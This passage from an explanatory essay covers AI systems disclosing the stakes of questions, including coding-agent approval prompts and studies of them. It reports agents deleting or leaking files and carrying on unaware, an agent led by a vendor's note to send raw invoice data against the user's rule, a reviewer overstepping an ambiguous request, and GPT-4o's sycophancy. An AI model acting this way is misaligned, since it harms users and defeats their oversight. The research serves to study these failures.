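# Should an AI disclose the real stakes when it asks people for decisions?

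## What it means to disclose the stakes of a question

AI systems ask people many questions. A coding assistant asks for permission to change a file, a chatbot asks which of two answers reads better, and a research tool asks how its user would settle a moral dilemma. The stakes of such a question are the consequences of the answer for the person asked and for others, along with how likely those consequences are and whether they can be undone. Stake disclosure means telling the person, before they decide, the consequences that would matter to their choice. Most of the theory behind it comes from medical ethics, where philosophers and doctors have argued since the 1970s about what a patient must be told before agreeing to treatment.

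Suppose an assistant on a home computer shows its user the question "Tidy up old files?" above a yes button and a no button. The folder in question holds 212 files that nobody has opened for two years, and among them are the only copies of the user's tax records. If the user clicks yes, the assistant deletes the lot. Several facts are missing from the question:

- the size of the possible loss: days of letters to banks and employers, and some receipts that nobody could replace
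- its likelihood: say the tax office asks one household in fifty to produce such papers
- whether the user can reverse it: the assistant erases the files outright and bypasses the recycle bin
- who else it affects: the user's wife files jointly, and half the receipts are hers
- later uses of the answer: the assistant stores the yes as permission to clear similar folders without asking

Understated framing is wording, layout or setting that leads a reasonable person to think less depends on the answer than actually does. To avoid it, an AI should give the material facts, meaning those a reasonable person in the user's position would consider significant when deciding. British judges applied this test to doctors in Montgomery v Lanarkshire. The AI doesn't need to list everything. If it asks to delete 212 files, naming them all would make the tax records easy to miss among old wallpapers. The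 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes this standard alongside two others, one based on what professionals customarily mention and one on what the particular patient would care about. Under the last, a blurred photograph of a dead dog might matter as much as the tax records. For most users, though, two lines are enough: "Delete 212 files for good? They include what looks like the only copy of your tax records."

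### Four ways to understate the stakes

The crudest way is a false statement. The assistant could add "All of these files have a backup" when none of them has.

Omission is more common, and it deceives people only because they expect to be told certain things. In *Informed Consent*, the bioethicists Millum and Bromwich give the example of a lumbar puncture, a needle into the lower spine, which leaves up to a third of patients with a spinal headache. Patients assume that a clinician will mention any risk that is both common and unpleasant, so if the clinician doesn't mention headaches, they infer that they needn't worry about them. People make the same inference when software offers to tidy a folder and mentions no risks.

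A description can also be true and still minimize what it describes. "Tidy up" is a loosely accurate term for deletion. Millum and Bromwich imagine a nurse who asks to "draw blood", takes two full pints, and then protests that the patient agreed. The phrase literally covers what the nurse did, but people ordinarily understand it to mean a much smaller amount. Describing an outcome as a gain rather than a loss can also minimize the stakes, since people judge outcomes against a reference point. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) describes a model as a "choice architect" that can make an option more or less attractive by framing it. That description would apply equally to a model that asks "Free up 40 GB?" and one that asks "Lose 212 files?", though both questions can refer to the same click.

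Finally, the setting can imply that the answer has no real effect. If the file question appears in a tutorial labeled "practice" that runs on the user's live disk, the user may think the answer changes nothing, even if every word on the screen is accurate. This is harder to fix than an omission, because extra facts about tax records don't help if the user takes them for part of the exercise. Someone has to tell the user that the exercise affects real files.

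Actual wording often mixes these. Millum and Bromwich give an example of what a consent form might say: "In rare cases, you might experience a transient headache". "Rare" is false, and "transient headache" makes a painful complication sound minor and easily treated.

### Askers who know and askers who have misjudged

An asker may withhold what it knows about the stakes, or it may be wrong about them itself. Millum and Bromwich illustrate the difference with two imaginary trials of a drug that has risks A, B, C and D. In the first, the researcher knows about A and B, and nobody knows about C or D. She tells the volunteer about A and B and says there may be unknown risks, and he agrees to take part. In the second, she also knows about C but doesn't mention it. The volunteer hears and understands the same thing in both trials, yet his consent seems valid only in the first. Millum and Bromwich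 explain that by withholding C, the researcher illegitimately controlled his decision. She would exercise the same control whatever her motive, even if she stayed silent to spare him worry.

They infer from this that the asker must disclose a fact if and only if she knows it, has reason to think it is relevant to the decision, and judges that the other person would reasonably expect to hear it.

An asker who should have looked into the stakes is still at fault for not knowing them. On this account, a researcher who has missed a risk reported in several prominent journals does not control the volunteer, because she knows no more than the volunteer does, but she fails in a separate professional duty to keep up with her field. A file assistant that sorts by date and never opens anything is in much the same position, with less excuse, since a quick look inside the folder would reveal the tax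 records. If looking would be too slow or too intrusive, the assistant can say, "I have not checked what these files contain." An assistant can also mislead its user by overstating the stakes. If it warns of permanent loss when a backup holds every file, the user may keep 40 GB of junk for no reason.

### The disclosure effect

How much does disclosure change what people choose? Suppose a researcher shows "Tidy up old files?" to 100 people and the fuller question to another 100, assigning people to the two groups at random. With the original wording 80% say yes. Among those who know the stakes 50% do. The disclosure effect is the share choosing an option when the stakes are stated, minus the share choosing it under the original wording:

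50% − 80% = −30 percentage points

These numbers are invented, but with real groups of that size the margin of error would be about ±13 points, so chance would be unlikely to explain an effect of −30. The effect can also be positive. For example, "Restart now?" might well get fewer yeses than a question that mentions the security hole the restart would close.

A larger effect doesn't prove that a disclosure is better, and its size is meaningful only when the stated stakes are accurate. A red banner warning that the user's financial records will be destroyed might cut the share of people who say yes by 60 points, to 20%. If the files can be recovered from a bin for thirty days, that drop measures people's reaction to an exaggerated warning.

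An effect of zero does not by itself justify withholding the stakes, either. If 80% of each group approves the deletion, learning about the tax records may still have turned ten people against it, while learning that their photographs were safe persuaded ten others. Comparing two separate groups cannot reveal such switching. A user whose answer stays the same can also use the information, for example by copying the tax folder to a memory stick before clicking yes.

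The philosophy is less settled. Millum and Bromwich's account gives some support to an asker who doesn't disclose the stakes, because it holds that withholding a fact controls a decision only if the fact could have been decisive. If it could not have been, the consent is still valid. But an asker seldom knows this beforehand, and an average over 200 strangers is weak evidence about the person being asked. Philosophers also disagree about what consent is for. In *Consent, Interaction, and the Value of Shared Understanding*, Healey rejects the Gate Opener Model, on which the central point of consent is to give people control over what others may do to them. If he is right, consent given without knowing the stakes can lack something valuable even when the person would have agreed anyway.

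### Informed consent, and what a choice reveals

Under the medical doctrine of informed consent, a doctor or researcher may, with some exceptions, intervene only if the patient agrees and the agreement meets four conditions. The doctor must tell the patient the relevant facts (disclosure), the patient must grasp them (understanding), nobody may coerce or manipulate the patient (voluntariness), and the patient must be capable of making the decision (competence). Patients often don't understand what they have been told. Millum and Bromwich cite a survey of American cancer patients in clinical trials, 29% of whom wrongly believed that the treatment being tested was already proven to be the best for their cancer. They argue that such consent can still be valid, because a person must understand only that someone is asking for consent, how to give or refuse it, and what act it would permit. The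 question "Tidy up old files?" may not meet even this standard, because a user who pictures the assistant sorting documents into folders has agreed only to sorting. The duties are lighter for trivial matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that a busy nurse may not owe anyone a long explanation of the remote risks of a clean needle.

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which are what people say they would choose, from revealed preferences, which are what they choose when the choice takes effect. Hypothetical bias is the gap between the two, and surveys about willingness to pay have measured it many times. Consequentiality is the belief of the person asked that their answer may affect what happens. Understated framing does not fit this scheme, because the choice takes effect but the chooser has little idea of the effect. The click on "yes" looks like a revealed preference,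 but it shows only that the person likes tidy folders. *Consent across power differentials*, an online essay, raises a further difficulty. It describes a babysitter who knows from experience what a child will notice, say and do in each setting, and who can therefore produce either answer, even without meaning to. An asker with that much foresight cannot treat the child's words or behavior as independent evidence of what the child wants.

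### Reasons for telling, and for keeping quiet

The usual argument for disclosure is that people should run their own lives, and they cannot do so if they misunderstand what they are deciding. This appeal to autonomy is probably not a sufficient justification by itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that doctors may not force surgery on a patient who refuses it because of a clear misunderstanding, even though such a refusal is hardly autonomous.

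Disclosure also affects who is responsible for the outcome. If the assistant deletes receipts that belong to the user's wife, it is fair to blame the user for clicking yes only if the user knew what the click would do. Other people may also rely on the answer later. A company that trains its next assistant on thousands of yeses to "Tidy up old files?" will have misleading evidence that people do not mind losing documents.

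One argument against disclosing the stakes is that it can overload people. Consent forms that cover every serious risk can grow so long that patients take in less of them. Disclosure can also distress people, and in medicine it can do physical harm through the nocebo effect, in which expecting a symptom helps to cause it. The law sometimes excuses doctors who reasonably believed that full disclosure would injure the patient, though few people, if any, would extend the excuse to outright lies. Some people also say they would rather not know. These objections are mostly reasons to make disclosure shorter, gentler or optional. Strategic answering is a harder problem. Residents who know that a survey will decide where a bus stop goes have a reason to exaggerate how often they would use it, so telling them the stakes can make their answers less truthful. People who know the stakes may also hesitate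 when somebody needs them to act.

Orson Scott Card's novel *Ender's Game* (1985) presents nearly the strongest possible case for hesitating. Humanity has barely survived two invasions by an insect-like species, and its space fleet trains gifted children to command its forces against a third. Ender Wiggin, aged ten, fights a series of battles in what he takes to be a simulator. In the last battle, vastly outnumbered, he sacrifices his fleet to destroy the enemy's home planet. His officers then tell him that the ships, the battles and the planet were real.

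SparkNotes quotes the defense given by Colonel Graff, the officer who recruited Ender: "It had to be a trick or you couldn't have done it." The fleet needed a commander with enough empathy to anticipate the enemy, and anyone with that much empathy would have refused to kill them. On Graff's premises, Ender had no substitute, there was no time to find one, and humanity's survival was at risk.

Readers have disagreed about Graff for forty years. He hid the truth because he expected it to change Ender's choice, which makes it highly material. Ender had already decided to become the tool Graff wanted, knowing that Graff manipulated him, and that could be read as a kind of advance permission. But he was a child, and nobody had asked him about this. The officers had also misjudged the stakes. Patheos' *‘Ender’s Game,’ Genocide, and Moral Culpability* recounts that the enemy had no further designs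 on Earth and had been trying to reach Ender throughout his training. The officers therefore hid the war from the person who was perhaps best placed to discover that it was unnecessary. Still, they did not know that when they acted, and if they had been right about the threat, a scruple about disclosure might have led to human extinction.

### When the assistant chooses the questions

Graff controlled nearly everything Ender saw. An AI assistant has less power, but it often chooses which questions to ask. In an account published by Bocconi University, the economist Martino Banchio describes how that choice shapes decisions. When someone asks for a restaurant, the assistant asks whether they want meat or fish, somewhere elegant or informal, and what their budget is. Its choice of questions does much to determine which restaurant they pick.

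*Controlling the Conversation* (Banchio, Liu and Perlroth, 2026) presents a mathematical model with no human subjects. In the model, an assistant has its own ranking of the options and divides them into groups at each step. The user can sense only each group's average appeal and picks the group with the highest average. Suppose the user would value three restaurants at 6, 10 and 0, and the assistant favors the first. It asks, "Would you like this one, or something else?" The other two average 5, so the user picks the first and never finds the one worth 10, even though the assistant said nothing false and offered every restaurant.

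The model also covers an assistant that leaves out options. The assistant does best by showing only its favorite if users know nothing about the options it leaves out. But if users can sense the average value of the hidden options and go elsewhere for them, the assistant never gains by hiding them. This result depends on users looking only one step ahead, and real diners may not.

In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 participants everyday decisions, such as choosing an apartment or buying a smart lock. For half of the participants, the assistant asked two clarifying questions before recommending anything. Two-thirds of the recommendations broke a stated requirement, for example by proposing a two-week installation when the deadline was one week. Participants who had answered questions accepted 60% of recommendations unchanged, compared with 46% in the other group.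 For faulty recommendations, the rates were 52% and 39%. Those who had answered questions also spent less time reading, an average of 55 seconds compared with 81.

Some of that extra acceptance was reasonable, because the recommendations did fit the preferences people had just expressed. But participants also accepted more of the faulty recommendations when the fault lay in a part of the decision the assistant had asked about (60%) than when it lay elsewhere (43%). Being asked seems to have reassured them that the recommendation was free of faults, as well as that it fit their preferences. Afterwards Zheng and colleagues explained each fault and asked who had noticed it. People who said they had noticed it had accepted the faulty paragraph 24% of the time, compared with 92% for those who said they had noticed nothing. Some of the first group may have misremembered, but a gap that wide suggests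 that most people who accepted a broken requirement did so because they had not seen it.

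## Approval prompts from coding agents

A coding agent is an AI system that writes software and runs commands on its user's computer. Like the assistant that offered to tidy up the tax records, it can delete files. The usual safeguard is an approval prompt, a request for permission to take one action. A developer may answer dozens or hundreds of these a day. In 2026, several groups measured how people answer them and whether better information changes what they approve.

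### From instruction to prompt

As Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, a session begins when the user opens the agent in a project folder and types a task. A program called the harness passes the task to a language model, which replies with a tool call, such as a request to read a file or run a command. The harness checks the call against its rules, then runs it, refuses it or asks the user. The harness then sends the result back to the model, which makes another call. A long session can go through hundreds of these rounds.

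Coding agents differ in when they ask for approval. By default, Claude Code originally asked before every command and file change, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. OpenAI's Codex lets the model edit anything inside the project folder and asks about other actions.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey by Wang, Li and Tian, found that most prompts in commercial products show only a raw command on a single line. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a user who asked Codex to replace one word in one file. The prompt displayed a dense script that checked whether the file existed, made the replacement and searched for the result. One menu option would approve the script and stop Codex from asking about `sed -i`, a general command for editing files in place. The user had to decode the script to learn that it would make only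 a small change, and choosing that option could also permit edits to other files.

Short commands can reveal even less. `python3 setup.py` runs whatever code is in setup.py. `cargo build` compiles a program written in Rust, but it can also run scripts that came with other people's packages, and those scripts may read or change any files the user can. In both cases the prompt accurately shows the whole command but omits the consequence, which depends on files the prompt doesn't show.

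The agent often doesn't know the consequence either. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents damaging or leaking files. Where a report described the agent's reaction, 68% of the agents had carried on as if nothing was wrong. Most of these agents seem to have missed the risk rather than concealed it. In 105 of the 290 cases, the user's review of the agent's requests was part of the problem. In 80 of those, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompts told the user too little. People publish disasters more readily than near misses, so these counts help explain how the damage happens but not how often.

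Approval prompts could give users more information. Cloudscape Design System's *User authorized actions* (2025), a set of Amazon guidelines for interface designers, includes a sample prompt for releasing a new version of an online service. The user learns from it that customers will move to the new version over about ten minutes and that switching back is possible for 24 hours. Another sample, for deleting three databases, contains their names, a warning that the deletion is permanent and includes the backups, and a note that other services still point to two of the databases. The guidelines also cover harmless actions, with a prompt for running tests that includes a statement that no files will change. This matters because users cannot tell which prompt deserves attention if tests and deletions come with the same worried tone.

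### Why a 97% approval rate proves little

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that users approved 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) put the figure at 97%. The company attributes the high approval rates to approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention because they have to approve things too often.

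A high approval rate alone can't establish whether users are paying attention. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 970 are harmless and 30 are dangerous. A user who reads every prompt and never makes a mistake will approve 97% of them. A user who reads nothing and refuses 30 at random will also approve 97%, but will let through about 29 of the dangerous ones. Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. Measuring attention requires knowing how often people approve commands they should refuse.

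The rise from 93% to 97% is just as hard to interpret. Users may have grown careless, the model may have made fewer bad requests, or the people answering may have changed. The 97% also covers only the prompts that people still saw. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off.

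Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of plans, the outlines an agent presents before it starts work. This rules out the explanation that developers accept whatever an agent puts in front of them. It may also suggest that people pay attention when they get a readable account of what will happen. *Reframing LLM Agent Security* offers some support for this, since it counts plans and line-by-line displays of file changes among the most informative things an agent shows.

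But plans also differ from prompts in their timing. A plan typically comes once, near the start of a task, while the user is still thinking about what they want, whereas prompts interrupt the work repeatedly. A developer may also reject a plan over a matter of taste, such as the choice of library, which doesn't arise with a command that lists the files in a folder. Someone could reasonably dislike 40% of plans and have no objection to 97% of commands. To find out whether the information makes the difference, an experimenter would have to show the same dangerous step, equally often, to some people as part of a plan and to others as a command.

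### One dangerous command among many

Anthropic's August article describes an experiment that avoids the problem of harmless commands. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so an approval did no damage. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior.

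Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands, including 800 that testers had approved. Testers refused six that the reviewer would have allowed, and neither stopped the remaining 110.

In a sample this large, chance could easily shift the 13.6% by about two points either way, but not by much more. It's less clear how well the figure describes developers at work. The testers had no code of their own at risk, so someone who approved a destructive command may have read it and decided, correctly, that it could ruin only a practice project. Developers say they make this distinction too. In Salerno, Gao and colleagues' *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 82.2% of the practitioners surveyed said they were more likely to grant permission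 in a controlled or isolated environment. Economists would also expect some difference because of hypothetical bias, the tendency to choose differently when the consequences aren't real. On the other hand, people who know that someone is evaluating them may read more carefully than they would at work.

Anthropic also did not publish how often the testers refused harmless commands, so it's hard to tell whether those who refused the dangerous one noticed the danger or were just more willing to say no in general. It did not explain how the experimenters decided when to show the dangerous command, either. If they chose the moment at random, the fall from 17% to 5% is good evidence of fatigue, because the setting was equally artificial early and late. Otherwise, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

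Even if fatigue caused the whole fall, it explains a small part of the failure. About 83% of testers approved the command early in the session, before they had much reason to be tired. Some may not have understood the command, and others may have trusted the agent or not cared about the project. Fewer prompts would not obviously have helped any of them.

Anthropic was also arguing for making automated review the default in its product. The same article promotes the longer unattended sessions this allows and reports that teams using it submit about 25% more code changes. That is a reason to want an independent replication, though the gap would remain large even under a skeptical assumption. If half of the 910 testers who approved the command would have refused it in their own project, people would have caught 57%, still well below 89%.

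The article backs up the experiment with records of real use, where real code was at stake. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with automated review. However, users had chosen their own mode, and a model graded the harm. The sample also included only flagged sessions, so these percentages can't show how often such harm occurs overall in either kind of session.

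### What developers say they do

In a study published in October 2026, Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the researchers suspect the true share is higher. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeats the point of being faster.

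The answers suggest that developers still check requests, but selectively. Most look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges (76.6%) and at unexpected requests (63.6%). One interviewee, whose agent once asked to delete the computer's C drive, demands a reason for any deletion and prefers to do it by hand. Selective checking is a sensible way to cope with a hundred prompts if dangerous requests look dangerous. It fails with `python3 setup.py`, which looks the same whatever the script does.

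Reminding developers that agents can do harm may not make them review requests more closely. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers about seven types of action, from internet access to destructive commands. Among those who knew of at least one security incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could affect both how many incidents they heard about and how many requests they approved. The survey can't show that the knowledge made anyone careless, but it suggests that a general awareness of danger doesn't replace knowing what a particular command will do.

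Careful code review didn't reliably carry over to approving agents' actions. Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved some type of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the rest. But those who inspected diffs, which mark each changed line, were less likely to approve destructive commands or changes to live systems this way. Wu and colleagues point out that a diff gives people something concrete to check. Cautious people may also be more likely both to inspect diffs and to look closely at risky actions.

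All these figures are self-reported, and the two surveys recruited participants partly through social media and personal contacts. Although 47.7% of developers said they read carefully, only 13.6% of testers caught the dangerous command. The developers may overstate how carefully they read, the testers may have had less to lose, or people may read a command in full without understanding what it does.

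### The invoice and the ledger

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, November 2026) tests whether a more detailed approval prompt leads to better decisions. In its opening example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the outside auditor "summary totals only". Text in a vendor's note misleads the agent into copying the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send the file to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor, the agent may send email, and the file name is unremarkable. Only someone who knows how the agent made the file can tell that sending it breaks the user's rule.

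Their proposed remedy is an approval screen called the Cumulative Consent Ledger, which follows four principles:

- **Restate the user's intent.** The screen quotes the original restriction, "summary totals only", word for word.
- **Bind the review to the exact action.** It shows the actual tool, file and recipient, taken from a separate monitor's record and not from the agent's own description.
- **Compose the consequence.** Just above the buttons, it states that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows and that sending it would give that file to the auditor.
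- **Keep every claim checkable.** Each part of that statement links to the recorded events behind it, and any gaps in the record appear as gaps.

The screen shows the rule and the consequence side by side, without labeling the action a violation, and leaves the judgment to the reviewer.

Hossain and colleagues compared the ledger with three simpler interfaces. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers and assigned 20 to each of the four interfaces. Every volunteer judged 12 requests, half legitimate and half in breach of the user's instructions, for a total of 960 decisions.

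| Interface | What the reviewer sees | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Action details | The description plus the exact file, recipient and other settings | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Chronological log | The same, plus the user's restriction and every earlier step in order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
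| Ledger | The same facts as the log, organized around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Compared with the conventional prompt, the ledger lowered approval of unsafe requests by 30.8 percentage points and approval of legitimate ones by 5.8. Ideally, approval of unsafe requests would have fallen by 55 points and approval of legitimate ones would not have fallen. An interface that merely frightened people would have lowered both by similar amounts, so most of this change looks like better judgment.

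Of the 30.8 points, 22.5 came from the first two steps, each of which added facts. This makes sense, because even a careful reader cannot tell from "send report.csv to the auditor" that the file contains raw invoice rows. The log includes that fact, though the reader may have to find it among a dozen entries. The ledger contains no facts beyond those in the log, but it saves the reader the work of connecting one entry to another.

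The benefit of that last step is uncertain. People approved 39 of 120 unsafe requests with the log and 29 with the ledger. After adjusting for task type, workflow length and trial order, Hossain and colleagues estimate a drop of 7.9 percentage points. Their 95% credible interval, the range that has a 95% probability of containing the true effect under their model, runs from a drop of 19.7 points to a rise of 3.8. The data are therefore consistent with a large improvement, no effect or a slight harm. The range is wide because each interface had only 20 users, and one person's answers tend to resemble each other. A single volunteer who approved everything would account for six of the unsafe approvals. Settling the question would require a trial with many more people.

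The ledger did no better than the log when a violation depended on a chain of earlier steps. People approved seven of 30 such requests with either one. A single sentence may be too short to explain a file that the agent made from a second file, which it had made from a third.

In ordinary work, far fewer than half of an agent's requests will be unsafe, which changes the tradeoff. If one request in a hundred is unsafe and people behave as they did in the study, the ledger would stop about three more unsafe actions per 1,000 requests than the conventional prompt. It would also lead people to refuse about 58 more legitimate requests and take nearly five more hours of their time. That might be worthwhile for messages to auditors, but it would be absurd for running tests. Reviewers who rarely see a violation may also stop looking for one, and Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become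 the main risk.

The ledger can also mislead people, since it is only as accurate as the monitor behind it. In a separate test, the monitor detected 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and marked the other six as having too little evidence to judge. A reviewer who sees a confident but wrong summary may be worse off than one who sees only the command, but the study did not test how people respond to wrong summaries. Without the user's instructions, the monitor raised false alarms on 15 of 120 harmless requests, up from five, because it lacked information about which sensitive actions the user had permitted.

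### Asking less often

One reply is that better wording doesn't help people who have no time to read it, so agents should ask fewer questions. Anthropic has taken this view. In August 2026 it made automated review the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps. A second model checks the agent's riskier actions and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's systems. After repeated blocks, the decision returns to the user.

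The case for fewer prompts is strong where the questions are trivial, since nobody gains from approving a test run for the fortieth time. It's less clear that people answer the remaining questions better. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulated reviewers who become more likely to approve with each prompt, and found that fewer prompts help only if the remaining ones are those that matter. The fatigue was an assumption of the simulation, so the result doesn't show how real people would respond.

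In a similar study, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying a lounge pass. One group approved or denied all 18. For a second group, a model let eight harmless actions through and asked about the other ten, including all seven that overreached. This is close to an ideal way to reduce the number of prompts, yet the second group blocked 53.9% of the overreaching actions, compared with 59.6% in the first.

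A third group wrote its own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. The number of prompts fell from 18 to about 11, but people in this group approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions they were asked about, compared with 40.3% for those who had to decide on everything. The reason can't be determined from Yan's design. Setting the rules may have reassured people that they had already dealt with the risks, much as the clarifying questions seem to have reassured participants in Zheng and colleagues' study.

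These results show that cutting the number of prompts by nearly half is not enough to make people careful with the rest. They don't refute the case for fewer prompts, though. Eighteen decisions may be too few to tire anyone, and the sharpest drop in Anthropic's study came after 50. Participants also had nothing real at stake, and some of the overreach was welcome, since 88% of the first group were happy for the assistant to call the airport.

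An agent can also ask less often by predicting the user's answers. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) built a model that learned from 205 people's choices about sharing data and predicted their other choices with 85.1% accuracy. The participants were responding to imagined scenarios, but a commercial version would probably learn from everyday clicks. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or deadlines rather than preference. A system that treats a tired user's clicks as preferences will keep granting permissions the user never really considered.

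Zhong and colleagues propose making mistakes easier to undo, so that fewer actions need a prompt. Their system, YoloFS, holds an agent's changes in a separate layer until the user accepts them. The agent can run `cargo build` without asking, and afterwards both agent and user can see which files it changed. YoloFS still prompts the user before the agent reads something sensitive, such as a private login key, because nobody can undo a leak. That prompt identifies the key, so the user learns far more from it than from the build command. In 11 test tasks with hidden side effects, agents detected and reversed the damage in eight, and the changes from the other three were still waiting for the user's review. That final review is the weak point, because more than half of the developers surveyed by Wu, Wermke and colleagues said they found large changes across many files difficult to check.

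Automated review creates its own disclosure problem. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, examined five commercial agents and found that the agents often force users to choose between frequent prompts and an automated reviewer that offers little transparency or control. Turning on such a reviewer carries risk, so users need to know what it will miss. In Anthropic's March tests, the reviewer let through 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. In most of the misses the company examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. One user had made the ambiguous request "Clean up the PR", meaning a proposed code change, and the reviewer treated this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history.

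Anthropic says that automated review is arguably a step backward for someone who reads every prompt carefully, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. If models learn when to request approval, people will see fewer prompts, but most will be about high-stakes changes like these. A prompt that shows only a command will be no easier to understand than it is now.

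## ChatGPT ratings, Pokémon Go scans and Project Maven labels

People who rate a chatbot's answers, film a statue for a game or draw boxes around buildings in photographs rarely see what their work does, whereas a developer who approves a command usually sees the result on their own computer within seconds. Companies pool this work with millions of other contributions, and the resulting system may affect strangers years later. In the three cases below, people agreed to a small act, but the companies that asked for it differed widely in how much they knew about where it would lead. OpenAI knew how it would use people's ratings but misjudged the effect. Niantic may not have foreseen who would eventually benefit from its players' scans. Google knew from the start that it was working for the Pentagon.

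### Rating an answer in ChatGPT

ChatGPT has thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under its answers. Most people would take a click as a rating of that answer. In April 2025, OpenAI also used the clicks to train GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how user ratings can affect ChatGPT's behavior. In training, the model writes responses to a prompt, and OpenAI scores them with several reward signals, which measure things like correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. Training then makes high-scoring responses more likely, so the model's behavior depends on how much weight each signal has. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the habit of flattering or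 agreeing with users at the expense of honesty.

Suppose a user has decided over one weekend to put all their savings into a café and asks for an opinion. The model writes a candid reply, which scores 8 on the primary signal and 5 on the signal from user ratings, and a flattering reply, which scores 6 and 9. If the primary signal has 90% of the weight, the candid reply scores higher overall, 7.7 to 6.3. If its weight falls to 60%, the flattering reply scores higher, 7.2 to 6.8, and training pushes the model toward flattery. These numbers are invented because OpenAI didn't publish the real ones. It's also unclear how much the ratings contributed to the problem. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI suspects that several changes that had looked beneficial separately caused the problem in combination.

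OpenAI released the GPT‑4o update on April 24 and 25. The new model flattered people, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. By Sunday, April 27, the company could see something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

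OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and some expert testers said the new model felt slightly off. But OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before release, its other tests looked good, and a small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released the model, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". The user trial was a weak check for sycophancy because OpenAI counts thumbs-up clicks among the results of such trials, and a model that has learned to win approval will tend to get more of them.

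The March 2026 version of OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* tells users that the company trains ChatGPT on their conversations unless they opt out. People who have opted out can still click a thumb, and OpenAI's help pages say that this feedback includes the entire conversation. The help pages also show a feedback form with a notice that OpenAI may use the current chat to improve and train its models. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* describes a similar rule for Claude, under which the company stores the whole related conversation when a user clicks either thumb. ChatGPT users may have seen different wording in April 2025.

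A user who reads all this learns that a rating can help train a model, but not that it may push the model to answer other people in the same way. For some users, though, the effect on privacy probably matters more than the effect on the model's tone. Someone who has opted out of training and then asks about a medical problem may click thumbs-up out of politeness, without realizing that the click shares the whole exchange. A short notice, such as "Rating this shares the full conversation with OpenAI", would let them decide before they click.

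A notice about the effect on other users is harder to write. "Your click changes how ChatGPT talks to 500 million people" would be misleading, since one click among so many changes almost nothing. OpenAI could instead ask, "Should ChatGPT answer other people like this?" Someone who enjoys praise for the café plan might not want ChatGPT to praise a friend's plan in the same way, so this question might get a different response from "Did you like this?", though that would need testing. Even with better wording, users wouldn't have been responsible for the April update. They reported what they liked, probably honestly, and OpenAI accepts that interpreting the reports correctly was its job. Training on such ratings could also teach a model to play down the stakes of its questions, if people give more approval to questions that don't worry them.

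### Scanning a street for Pokémon Go

Pokémon Go is a 2016 phone game in which players find cartoon creatures at real locations. In 2021 its developer, Niantic, began giving players in-game rewards for scanning places. Pokémon GO Hub's *Did Pokémon GO Scans Help Build Drone Tech?* explains that a player had to choose a public landmark, film it while walking around it, and upload the video. The reward might be a Poffin, a useful treat in the game. Players who only caught Pokémon contributed no scans.

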